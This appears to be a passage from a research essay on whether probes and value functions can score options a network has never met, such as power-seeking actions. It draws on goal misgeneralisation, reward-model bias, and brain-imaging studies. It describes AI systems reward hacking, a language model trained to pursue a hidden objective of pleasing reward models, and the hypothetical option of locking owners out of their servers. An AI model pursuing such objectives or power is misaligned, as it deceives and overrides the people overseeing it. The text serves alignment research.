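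Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the differences between paired examples all point in roughly the same direction. This finding could help researchers decide whether a model has a single direction for power. If the differences for military, economic and expert power point in different directions, researchers should treat the three kinds of power as separate features. Models also have opposite attitudes to coercive and non-coercive power, which is another reason to check.

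### Matched pairs

A better test would use pairs of options that differ only in how much power they give. Researchers would read the value signal for both options, then change only the model's representation of power and see whether the signal changes too. None of the studies above does all of this, but several do part of it.

To check that their emotion directions respond to meaning, Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose in sentences such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". Pairs for power could be written the same way, using a sentence such as "You get permission to edit N of the company's 500 web pages" with N equal to 3 or 300. A larger N also suggests more work, so the test needs a comparison such as "You proofread N of the company's 500 web pages". Going from 3 to 300 might raise the value signal by 0.5 for editing and lower it by 0.4 for proofreading. If the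 extra work lowers the signal equally in both cases, the extra power accounts for 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9. The pairs would also need versions with and without the company's consent, because a model may assign positive value to authorised power and negative value to unauthorised power.

The researchers would fit the value probe without any options about power, so power would be new to the probe, though not to the network. The nearest precedent is the test in which Gilg and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. They also derived the preference vector from other choices, but their pairs differed in harmfulness, not power.

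The direction for power must come from other material, such as Zou and colleagues' ranked scenarios, and it will probably overlap with directions for approval or harm. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) deals with a similar problem when steering one behaviour also affects another, and tests what happens when the overlap is removed. If p is the direction for power and q is the direction for approval, the corrected direction is

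p′ = p − (p·q / q·q) q

With p = (3, 4) and q = (1, 0), p·q is 3 and q·q is 1, so p′ is (0, 4). Moving along p′ no longer changes the approval reading. But this subtraction removes only the overlaps that researchers have thought to measure.

Researchers can then take the option with more power and set its position along p′ to match its partner's. This uses an amount of power that the model represents naturally, so it is less likely to produce strange activations than adding an arbitrary amount. If the model prefers the more powerful option because of its power, the preference should disappear.

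Researchers would also need to confirm that the intervention changed how the model represents power. Berg and Kaiser checked their comparison directions, such as indoor versus outdoor, by steering the model and asking it to describe its surroundings. In most cases the answer shifted as intended. For power, researchers could ask the model which option gives more control. If the answer doesn't change, they can conclude little from an unchanged preference.

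The value score can also change simply because the vector added by the intervention overlaps with the probe's weights. If the value probe has weights (0.6, 0.8) and the intervention adds (2, 0) to the activations, the score rises by 1.2 whatever the network does. The added vector stays in the residual stream, so the score from a probe with the same weights in a later layer would also rise by 1.2, even if the layers in between did not respond to it. If the later score instead rises by 3, those layers have contributed 1.8, which is evidence that the network itself treats the extra power as favourable. The model's choices provide a separate check because they are measured without the probe.

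If the model does represent the option as giving a different amount of power after the intervention, there are four possible results:

| Value signal, beyond the arithmetic | Choice | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes | Changes | Power affects how much the model values these options |
| Changes | Stays the same | The signal responds to power, but other considerations decide the choice |
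| Stays the same | Changes | Power affects the choice by a route that the probe misses |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model represents power but gives it little weight here |

This test works best on pairs of options that the model otherwise values about equally, because a strong preference for one option could hide a small effect of power on the choice. Researchers would also have to repeat it in different settings, such as calendars, budgets and server passwords, and with power that the model cannot use. If the effect stays about the same across these settings, researchers have some basis for applying it to an option the model has never been offered. If it disappears whenever the power is useless, the model values power as a means, and predicting the value of a new option would also require knowing what the model expects to do with the power.

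## How do trained value functions and reward models score what they never saw?

To find out whether a language model values power, researchers must find a value signal and then work out what it measures. Some other networks output a value directly. A game-playing agent's value function estimates how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation, and a reward model scores answers a language model might write. Researchers can also train small agents from scratch and leave a kind of situation out of training completely, so they can test the network on options it has never seen.

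An agent's value function estimates

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where s is the current situation, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In an unfamiliar situation, the estimate can be wrong about the reward, or it can be a poor guide to what the agent will do. These errors don't always go together. If an agent has learned to pursue the wrong thing and its value function favours the same thing, the estimate is wrong about the reward but still predicts the behaviour.

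### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies and other hazards to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels where the coin, the only source of reward, always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the hazards but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

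An agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A simple program that chose at random among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. The agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

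Besides the value function, these agents have a policy, which chooses the next action. Training uses the value function to measure whether an action turned out better than expected, but the policy doesn't use it to choose actions. The policy and the value function share the same visual network.

Langosco and colleagues tested the value function on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Someone with only these values could have correctly predicted that the agent would run past the coin.

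The value function was a worse guide to what the agent did at the wall. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value peaked while the agent was touching the wall and fell once it had gone through. The agent carried on through the wall all 114 times it got there, whereas an agent that followed this value would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The value function had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. This difference never showed in training because the wall was solid.

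A value signal can therefore match an agent's behaviour in every familiar situation without causing it. Changing the value output would show this even on ordinary levels, because no later computation uses that output and so the agent's next action cannot change.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents ignored moved coins far less often, and more randomisation helped further. The 2% change had this effect even though ignoring coins would have lost an agent very little reward. If running right collects about 55% of moved coins, an agent that ignores coins misses 45% of the reward in 2% of levels, or 0.9% of the total.

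Training may fail to correct a flaw that lowers average reward only slightly. For example, an agent meant to collect a coin loses little reward on average by ignoring it, but loses all the reward in a level where it misses the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation remains possible when training only approximately maximises average reward. In the paper's model, it is not possible when training approximately minimises worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best achievable. In experiments on small grid worlds, standard training on randomised levels still produced misgeneralisation. Regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

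### What attribution would have predicted

Before the coin-moving experiment appeared, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, looked inside an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. Its value output is roughly the probability that it will complete the level, discounted for time. They used attribution to divide this value among the objects on the screen. To do this, they raised one layer's activations together from zero to their actual levels and added up how much each one contributed to the change in value along the way. Coins usually made a positive contribution, and enemies and buzzsaws a negative one.

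The team checked these results by editing the network. After they removed the direction for buzzsaws, the agent lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. The unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when they were made invisible, so the network must also have detected buzzsaws in ways the researchers had not found.

This published agent also runs past moved coins unless it happens to bump into them, even though the positive contribution from coins, taken at face value, suggests that it will seek a coin anywhere. Hilton and colleagues had pointed out that such contributions are ambiguous because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

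Attribution is better than a fitted probe at separating these two cases because it follows the network's calculation. If the network adds a contribution from each object, attribution recovers the amounts. It is less reliable when the coin matters only in combination with the wall. Let c be 1 if a coin is present and 0 if not, and define w the same way for the wall. One network might compute the value as (c + w)/2 and another as c × w.

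| | Value is (c + w)/2 | Value is c × w |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin and wall together | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution to the coin when both are present | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin without the wall | 0.5 | 0 |

For the second network, raising c and w together from 0 to 1 increases the value from 0 to 1 as t², where t is the fraction of the increase completed. At each point the coin contributes at a rate of t, and the integral of t from 0 to 1 is 0.5. Both networks therefore give the coin the same attribution on every familiar image, even though the second assigns no value to a coin on its own. An image edited to remove the wall but keep the coin would distinguish the two networks.

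On levels with moved coins, attribution generally gave the coin no positive value. That fits the second network, but the features that detect coins may also respond more weakly when the wall is absent. Hilton and colleagues note that their method works on any output, so researchers could also apply it to the policy, which would be more relevant to predicting what the agent does.

Another approach is to look for several goals that fit the training data equally well. Armstrong and colleagues recorded the start of 50 levels with moved coins, without any information about reward, and used their company's proprietary algorithm to compare them with the training levels. The algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. If a person picked the right candidate from two example images, the agent trained on it collected 71.70% of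 moved coins. An agent trained on the average of the two collected 65.42%. The algorithm can detect that the goal is ambiguous before anyone resolves it, but it needs examples of the new situation.

### Choosing between unfamiliar objects

In CoinRun the designers clearly wanted the agent to get the coin, but sometimes training doesn't settle which new option is the right one. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then put it in mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. The gem matched the old goal in colour and the line matched it in shape. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem.

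Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents and found that shape usually had a stronger influence than colour, so the earlier result doesn't support a general rule that colour beats shape. Each agent learned to reach one object, and most then learned to reach a second in a separate stage of training. No training maze contained two objects, so choosing between objects was new to these networks. The researchers tested 276 pairs of objects 100 times each. The pairs included a colour and two shapes that had never appeared in training.

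The agents chose fairly consistently. Brown and Young summarised each agent's choices with one Elo score per object. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest. Like fitted utilities, these scores can't provide a value for an object that appeared in none of the choices.

The order of training also mattered. Agents often remained attracted to features of the first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could substantially change an agent's preferences. Brown and Young built a simple simulation of how the weights on features change during training. It predicted agents' choices well from their training history alone, including for types of training sequence it had not been fitted on. At least when developers know the training history, reading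 an agent's internal representations would be worth the effort only if it predicted choices better than this kind of simulation.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent needed keys to open chests, and only chests brought reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the test had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A network can therefore keep pursuing a means to reward when more of it no longer helps, which is one reason a language model's attitude to power is hard to interpret.

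### A diamond within reach

Value functions can also correctly score new arrangements of familiar things. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studied an agent trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and it gains or loses 0.1 for changes in health. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers added or removed a diamond and an iron pickaxe in recorded game states and compared the value output for the four combinations.

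The value was highest with both present in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers excluded states in which the agent could have made the missing pickaxe on the spot. In the corresponding test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%.

This ordering alone doesn't show that the value function had learned the relationship between diamonds and pickaxes. A function that adds 1 for any diamond and 1 for any pickaxe would also rank the state with both highest. But Naderi and colleagues found that giving the agent more tools and materials generally lowered the value, apparently because a full inventory means few achievements remain. If an iron pickaxe lowers the value when no diamond is in view and raises it when one is, a simple sum of the two can't explain the results. A more direct test would compare how much adding a diamond raises the value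 with and without the pickaxe.

The agent had plenty of experience with this combination, and it collected a diamond in 35% of 10,000 recorded episodes. Versions of the network saved earlier in training are more informative about unfamiliar options. The value function's orderings for an achievement could be erratic before the agent had ever completed it, but they improved once the agent began to succeed. The value function seems to have learned these rules largely from experience, rather than inferring them in advance from what it knew about the parts. This evidence is weak, though, because an early network is also less capable in general.

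The agent surprisingly ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava, which stops the game without a penalty, whereas starving reduces its health points. Zero is meaningful for the agent's value output, unlike for a fitted utility, because a finished episode brings no further reward. A negative value therefore means that the agent is predicted to do worse by continuing than by stopping. The value was negative in 71.84% of the states just before the agent entered lava, but not in the remaining 28%, so the sign alone does not reliably predict what the agent will do. The agent stopped walking into lava when the researchers added a 2-point penalty for dying.

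### Plans the agent would rarely follow

The CoinRun and Crafter agents act without consulting their value functions, but MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, uses value estimates to choose its moves. It learns a model of the game, simulates possible sequences of moves in that model, and favors moves that lead to high predicted rewards and values. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested these predictions in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the learned model predicted with the true total for every possible short sequence of moves from each sampled situation.

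The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the policies that the same agents later adopted. An agent may therefore have a poor estimate of a plan it will follow after more training.

These are errors about reward, and they don't by themselves make the estimates useless for predicting choices. If MuZero overestimates a bad plan, it may follow the plan for that reason. But its choice also depends on a prior, which is a separate output that says how promising each move looks before any simulation. At each step, the search tries the move with the highest total of

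Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's estimated value so far, p is its prior probability, N is the number of simulations so far, n is the number that tried this move, and c is about 1.25. Suppose the search has spent 25 simulations on a familiar move with a prior of 0.9 and an estimated value of 0.5. That move's total is about 0.72. An untried move with a prior of 0.01, whose value starts at zero, has a total of only about 0.06. If nothing else changes, the search won't try it until about 1,600 simulations have passed, however good the model would predict it to be.

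MuZero's prior thus keeps the search away from the moves that the model is worst at judging. When He and colleagues gave every move the same prior and relied on the learned model, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than planning with the game's true rules. If a researcher used MuZero's model to evaluate an unusual plan, the estimated reward may be wrong, and the agent itself might never compute that estimate. To predict the agent's choice, the researcher would also need to check the prior.

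### Reward models and unusual answers

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers add a single-score output, typically a weighted sum of the final activations, and train the whole network on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The output resembles a linear probe for human preferences, except that training also adjusts the activations.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary contains about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including fragments of words and computer code. Many of these tokens are unlikely to have appeared as answers in the reward models' training data, though the underlying language models had been trained on them.

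The reward models generally scored positive words above negative ones, but the details varied a great deal. One model gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder" and its lowest mostly to violent words and slurs. Another from the same developer ranked "freedom" near the top and gave its lowest scores mostly to pieces of code. The researchers also compared the models' rankings of more than 7,000 people, things and concepts with rankings by volunteers on a website. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between pairs of reward models and only 0.29 between a reward model and the volunteers.

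Some of the errors seem to come from features that occurred together in training. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd, but the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that the models learn to penalise references to minority groups themselves because these references appear disproportionately in answers that raters reject as unsafe. The volunteers were not a representative sample, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

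A follow-up found that a reward model's scores also depend on the language model it starts from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The Llama versions gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Removing most of it seemed to require more than about 100,000 comparisons. Even then, reward models based on a third language model, Qwen, differed from the other two.

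In this case, measuring the original language models before reward training would have been useful, because they already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to these words. The researchers compared the two models' probabilities for each of 85,517 shared tokens, giving more weight to tokens that at least one model was likely to use. "Freedom" leaned most towards Llama, and "Love" leaned second most towards the other model. This comparison predicts the direction of the difference between two reward models, but not the score that either will give to a particular answer.

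### Scores under pressure

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reports a more controlled test of features that occur together, using a small reward model trained on data where the phrase "Yes, you are right." tended to accompany correct answers. When the researchers changed how often the phrase and correctness went together, the model's accuracy was as low as 47%, slightly below the 49% for random scores. As in the example with approval and power, ordinary held-out data would not have exposed the problem, but adding the phrase to an answer and checking whether the score changed would have.

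New answers cause more trouble when a search is selecting for high scores. Christian and colleagues ran such a search on one of their ten reward models. The best single tokens scored about 4.6 on the "greatest thing" question, but the word "LIFE" with a formatting mark before it and a full stop after it scored 9.4. Training a language model to maximise a reward model's score involves a similar search.

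*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested whether better training data would solve this. The researchers collected answers from a run in which a language model had exploited a reward model, and used them to train a new reward model. The old and new reward models were about equally accurate on test data. A language model trained against the new one again found ways to get high scores without giving better answers, most of them new. A scoring system that works on typical options can therefore fail on options selected for their high scores. This matters for value probes too, because a developer who used one to choose among many plans would tend to pick plans that it overrates.

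### An objective that covered untrained cases

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model an unusual objective. They first trained it on documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring a particular quirk of style, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents. It had apparently learned a general rule, to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, and applied that rule to behaviour that training had never rewarded.

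The model had read descriptions of these behaviours but had never carried them out. Information that only described reward models came to influence the model's own choices. The same thing would have to happen for an assistant's knowledge about power to start affecting what it does with a company's passwords.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The teams were looking for a general objective, not a value for each option. A general objective can cover untested cases, but only in combination with the model's beliefs. To predict whether this model will write in rhyme, someone who knew its objective would still need to know whether it believes reward models give rhyming answers higher scores.

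## Can a reading be taken before the network has met the option?

A linear probe can't produce a score until the network has processed some input. Researchers usually supply a description of the option, as Gilg and colleagues did when they fitted their probes on tasks shown alone. But once a model has processed the sentence "You can lock the owners out of their servers for good", it has met that option in words, even if nobody ever gives it the passwords. An edited image of the screen can introduce an option to a game-playing agent in the same way. A reading can therefore be taken before the network is offered the option or chooses it, but not before the network has processed some representation of it.

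### Three kinds of reading

Researchers get closest to a decision by recording activations while the model is choosing. They can stop the model before its first word, so it never acts. But the model must have the option or appear to have it, which brings back the problem of staged offers.

A reading can be taken from a description alone, without offering the network the option, which is attractive when the option is dangerous. But this requires the further assumption that the network evaluates an option the same way when it only processes a description as when it can act. A sentence about locking owners out of their servers could come from a novel, a news report or an exam question, and the model has nothing to decide in any of these cases.

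The third kind of reading uses no description of the option. Researchers read the value of familiar options that share its features and combine the results. Suppose a probe gives these scores:

| Option | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Read the company's calendar for an hour | 1.0 |
| Read the company's calendar for good | 0.9 |
| Lock the owners out of their servers for an hour | 0.4 |

Making the calendar access permanent lowers the score by 0.1. If permanence always has this effect, locking the owners out permanently should score 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The network's actual value for that option could be far lower, because permanence matters much more for a lockout than for calendar access.

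Combining the activations before applying the probe does not help. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the activations for the three options in the table, the obvious estimate for the new one is h₃ + h₂ − h₁. A linear probe with weights w and constant b scores this as

w·(h₃ + h₂ − h₁) + b = (w·h₃ + b) + (w·h₂ + b) − (w·h₁ + b) = 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 0.3

which is the same answer. Researchers could learn more by inserting the combined activations into an early layer and letting the later layers process them, since those layers might respond to a permanent lockout in a way that the sum does not capture. But then the network has met the option after all, just without words. A reading that comes before any encounter is a calculation from the network's other values, and it is only as good as the assumptions of coverage, identification and linearity behind it.

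### Predicting people's choices before they choose

Economists face a similar problem when they want to know how much people would pay to keep a coastline pristine. They can't put the coastline up for sale, and people tend to overstate what they would pay when asked hypothetically. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013) tested whether brain activity could predict choices that people had not yet been asked to make.

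Participants lay in a scanner and looked at pictures of 100 snacks, three times each. They knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one snack at the end, but not that they would have any say in which. The scanner tracked blood oxygen, an indirect measure of brain activity, in about 45,000 small cubes of grey matter. After the scan, the researchers unexpectedly asked participants to make a series of choices between two snacks, and any one of these choices might determine what they ate.

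The method of prediction closely resembles a linear probe. If D is the list of differences between a person's responses to two snacks, the predicted probability of choosing the first is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(γ₀ + γ·D)))

where γ is a list of weights and γ₀ is a constant. For each of 17 people, the researchers fitted the weights on 48 pairs and predicted the choices in the two pairs they had left out, then repeated this until they had predicted all 50. No snack appeared in more than one pair, so both snacks in a left-out pair were new to the model.

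The predictions were right 61.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 68% of the time for nine people, which was clearly better than guessing, but only about 54% of the time for the other eight, which was not detectably better. Predictions for the group were more accurate. Using brain responses averaged over 27 people, the researchers correctly predicted whether a snack's average rating would be above or below the median 73% of the time.

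The model was as confident about the people for whom it failed as about the others, with an expected accuracy of about 73% in both groups. The researchers looked for signs that would separate the groups in advance, such as attentiveness, strength of preference or head movement, and found none. A developer using a value probe could likewise be unable to tell in advance when it will fail.

An earlier version of the experiment gave an accuracy above 80%, which turned out to be spurious. The first ten people had chosen between 200 pairs drawn from the same 100 snacks, so a snack in a held-out pair had usually appeared in other pairs too. With so many measurements, some spot in the brain probably happened to respond to one snack alone. The model could use that spot to identify the snack and predict the choice from how the snack had ranked in other pairs, without detecting anything about value.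 A value probe could do the same if researchers held out only pairs.

This is good evidence that people evaluate things to some extent before they face a choice. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar options, because the researchers had selected people who regularly ate such foods. The signal may also include more than value. Accuracy fell when the researchers used only the two regions best known for representing value, and they point out that attention and arousal also tend to vary with value.

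Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Random Utility*, give another reason for caution. They reanalysed an experiment in which people viewed 20 consumer items while in a brain scanner and later chose between every pair. The original analysis ranked the items by brain response and predicted that people would choose the higher-ranked item in each pair. The prediction was correct for 56% of choices overall and 83% of choices between the items furthest apart in the ranking. Webb and colleagues found substantial measurement error, and the brain data predicted choices barely as well as ratings of price and quality did. A value reading may therefore be of little use unless the options differ greatly in value.

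In 2013, neuroscientists in London and Oxford came closer to testing a new option by inventing 13 foods from pairs of familiar ingredients, including tea jelly and a smoothie of avocado and raspberry. The 19 people in the main group saw these foods but did not taste or smell them. As they chose between the foods in a scanner, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, rose and fell with the value of the food they chose.

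Brain cells respond less strongly when something activates them twice in a row. The researchers used this effect to study how the brain represented foods that nobody in the group had tasted. They asked people to imagine an ingredient and then one of the new foods. At first, the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, which is important for memory, responded less strongly to tea jelly after tea than after avocado. Imagining tea jelly thus seems to reactivate some of the cells that represent tea.

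The effect faded as people imagined the new foods repeatedly, and it was weaker in a second group who had tasted each food once. The brain seems to assemble a new food from memories of its ingredients only until it has a separate representation of the whole. The experiment does not show that the value of tea jelly is the sum of the values of tea and jelly. The results also suggest that repeated questions about a new option can change how a person represents it. With a language model, researchers can repeat the first encounter as often as they like by starting a fresh conversation, because the model's weights normally stay the same while it runs.

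### A value already fixed by the weights

On one view, a network's value for an option exists before anyone describes the option to it. A pocket calculator that has never multiplied 417 by 386 contains no record of 160,962, but its circuits already determine that it will display this number when someone enters the multiplication. Likewise, for any exact input that presents an option, a trained network's weights determine how likely the network is to choose it. This likelihood is a disposition, like fragility, and exists even if the network never processes the input.

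This view also matches developers' interest in what a system would do if it had the chance. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act when they ask whether language models have beliefs and desires. For an option the network has never processed, only the disposition exists so far.

The weights determine a choice for each complete text, including the wording of the offer and everything earlier in the conversation, but they need not determine one value for the option across all those texts. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that stay the same across the characters a model plays. If a single underlying agent were behind every character, a probe fitted on several characters might be expected to find that agent's preferences, but they found no clear sign of any. On this evidence, the weights fix what the model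 would choose as a particular character in a particular context, and there may be no further fact about what the network itself prefers.

### A value built with the representation

On another view, the network has a general procedure for evaluating options, but an option has no value until the network builds a representation of it. The tea jelly experiment fits this view, since people seem to have assembled a representation when they needed one. The way a language model runs also fits, because the model has no activations corresponding to an option, and so nothing for a probe to read, until it receives the option's description.

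The two views differ on what a complete record of a system's attitudes would contain. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes "thought logging", which means building systems that record an AI's relevant attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, over time. If desires are dispositions, a complete log would have to cover every option the AI could ever meet, so it would never be finished. If the AI builds its desires as it goes along, the log needs an entry for an option only once the AI has considered it.

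Whether a network has desires at all is a separate dispute. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher and one of Gilg's co-authors, considers the arguments on both sides in *Desire in AI*, a forthcoming chapter listed on PhilPeople, and adds that cases from AI can help to evaluate proposed conditions for desire. An option that a network has never represented is one useful case. A theory on which desire requires representing its object implies that the network has no desire about the option, while a theory that requires only a tendency to act allows that it might.

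Another of the papers listed there is about which entity connected with a language model would count as a mind. Two of its three favoured candidates are tied to a particular running instance of the model. If preferences belong to such an instance, there is no mind to have them before a conversation begins.

For prediction, the two views differ less than they seem to, because someone who thinks a network constructs values on demand can accept that its weights determine what it will construct. But if a value depends on the process of constructing it, the context at the time should affect it, and there is evidence that context can change a network's representations a great deal.

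Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, the model on which Gilg and colleagues obtained their clearest results. They gave it yes-or-no questions followed by each possible answer and fitted a direction that separates factual answers from non-factual ones. Then they told the model it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. On questions not used in the fitting, non-factual answers now scored higher than factual ones. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

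These directions may have tracked only which answer was expected, so Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day examples in the fitting to obtain a direction that followed the facts in both settings. They replayed two conversations to the model as though it had taken part in them, one about whether it was conscious and one in which it praised the power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The readings reversed on questions about the subject of the conversation but stayed roughly the same on general science questions. The model's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

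When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the readings switched back and forth with the role. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even when one was about a conscious language model. The researchers think the representations follow the role the model is playing, and doubt that its underlying knowledge or beliefs have changed. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and slight in a 4-billion-parameter version, so more capable models may be harder to read in this respect.

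A reading of a dangerous option in an empty conversation might therefore be the opposite of the reading after an hour of work on a company's servers. Lampinen and colleagues did not test a value probe, though, and a reversed reading is harder to interpret for values than for facts. Sound cannot travel through a vacuum whatever the conversation has been about, so a reversed reading on that question is a failure of the probe. A reversed value reading could also mean that the model's preference has changed and the probe has tracked the change, as Gilg's probe did when a prompt told the model to hate cheese. Researchers can distinguish a failed probe from a changed preference by observing the model's choices, but not when the option is too dangerous to offer.

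The description of an option is also part of the context. Lampinen and colleagues say they cannot rule out that asking a question shifts the model's representations, for example by changing the role the model is playing. The sentence "You can lock the owners out of their servers for good" might itself put the model in the role of a rogue machine.

A longer description can give a network information that a single sentence lacks. *ICLR* (2025), a paper on in-context learning of representations, gave a language model sequences of words that followed the links of an arbitrary graph. The links were unrelated to the words' usual meanings, but with enough examples the model's representations suddenly reorganised to match them. The new structure also appeared for words that already have a strong order, such as the days of the week, but it did not override that order. So when researchers describe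 a new kind of option in familiar words, the old meanings may still influence the reading.

A new representation also does not necessarily affect what the model does. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) used the same kind of task and found that models often could not flexibly use what they had represented. A model might accurately represent an unfamiliar option from a long description, and a probe might find a value in that representation, without the model being able to use the representation when it chooses.

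### When descriptions disagree

A third view is that there may be no single value to find. A surgeon can truthfully say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die. Similarly, someone can describe one act as "locking the owners out of their servers for good" or as "permanently ending the owners' access to their servers". If a network evaluates such descriptions differently and none is more accurate than the others, nothing singles out one reading as the value of the option itself.

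*Belief or Circuitry* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model can represent two incompatible ways of organising the same material at once. The researchers mixed sequences from two different graphs in one prompt, and at intermediate mixtures the model represented both structures along perpendicular directions. When they copied in late-layer activations from a run based on one structure, the model's predictions shifted almost completely to that structure. If evaluations work in a similar way, a model could represent an act both as securing a system and as stealing it, and the wording could determine which evaluation guides the choice.

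Researchers can test for this by describing the option in several ways. Suppose ten faithful descriptions give these readings:

0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.8

The rival option has a reading of 1.0. Four descriptions of the new option give it a lower reading and six give it a higher one, so which option ranks higher depends on the description. If the readings are on the same scale as the fitted utilities and the two variances in the Thurstonian formula add up to 1, the predicted chance that the network picks the new option is about 21% (Φ(−0.8)) with the lowest reading and about 79% (Φ(0.8)) with the highest.

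In deployment the network will meet the option under some particular description, so an average over descriptions is not enough to tell whether the network will value the option above its rival. The ten readings average 1.1, slightly above the rival's 1.0. With a thousand descriptions that varied in the same way, the standard error of the average would be only about 0.016, and a researcher could be almost certain that the average was above 1.0. Yet four in ten of those descriptions would still put the option below its rival.

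The meaning of the spread depends on its source. Webb and colleagues contrast two models of people whose choices vary. In one, each item has a single core value, which the person perceives with some error. In the other, the preferences themselves vary from occasion to occasion. If the first model is right for a network, averaging over descriptions brings researchers closer to the core value. If the second is right, the average hides real changes in what the network would choose.

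The probe may also respond to features of the wording that don't affect choice. Researchers can check this with safe options. They could describe a calendar task in ten ways, read the value each time, and then offer the network the task in each wording. If its choices vary with the readings, the wording changes its preference. If the readings vary but the choices stay the same, the probe is unreliable, and its readings for a dangerous option deserve less trust.

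Some variation is harmless, because it affects both options equally. Suppose formal language lowers every reading:

| Style of description | New option | Rival | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Casual | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The ranges overlap because a formal description of the new option scores below a casual description of the rival. But when both descriptions are in the same style, formal or casual, the new option scores 0.2 higher. Researchers should therefore compare descriptions that match in style and length, and treat the order as fixed only if it is the same in every comparison. Since context can also reverse a reading, they should repeat the comparisons after different conversations.

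The test depends on researchers correctly judging whether each description is faithful. If one leaves out "for good", it describes a different option, so its reading may well differ. Researchers could ask the model factual questions after each description, such as who will have access next year and whether anyone can undo the change. Before looking at the value readings, they should discard descriptions that lead to different answers, so that they can't keep only the descriptions whose readings agree.

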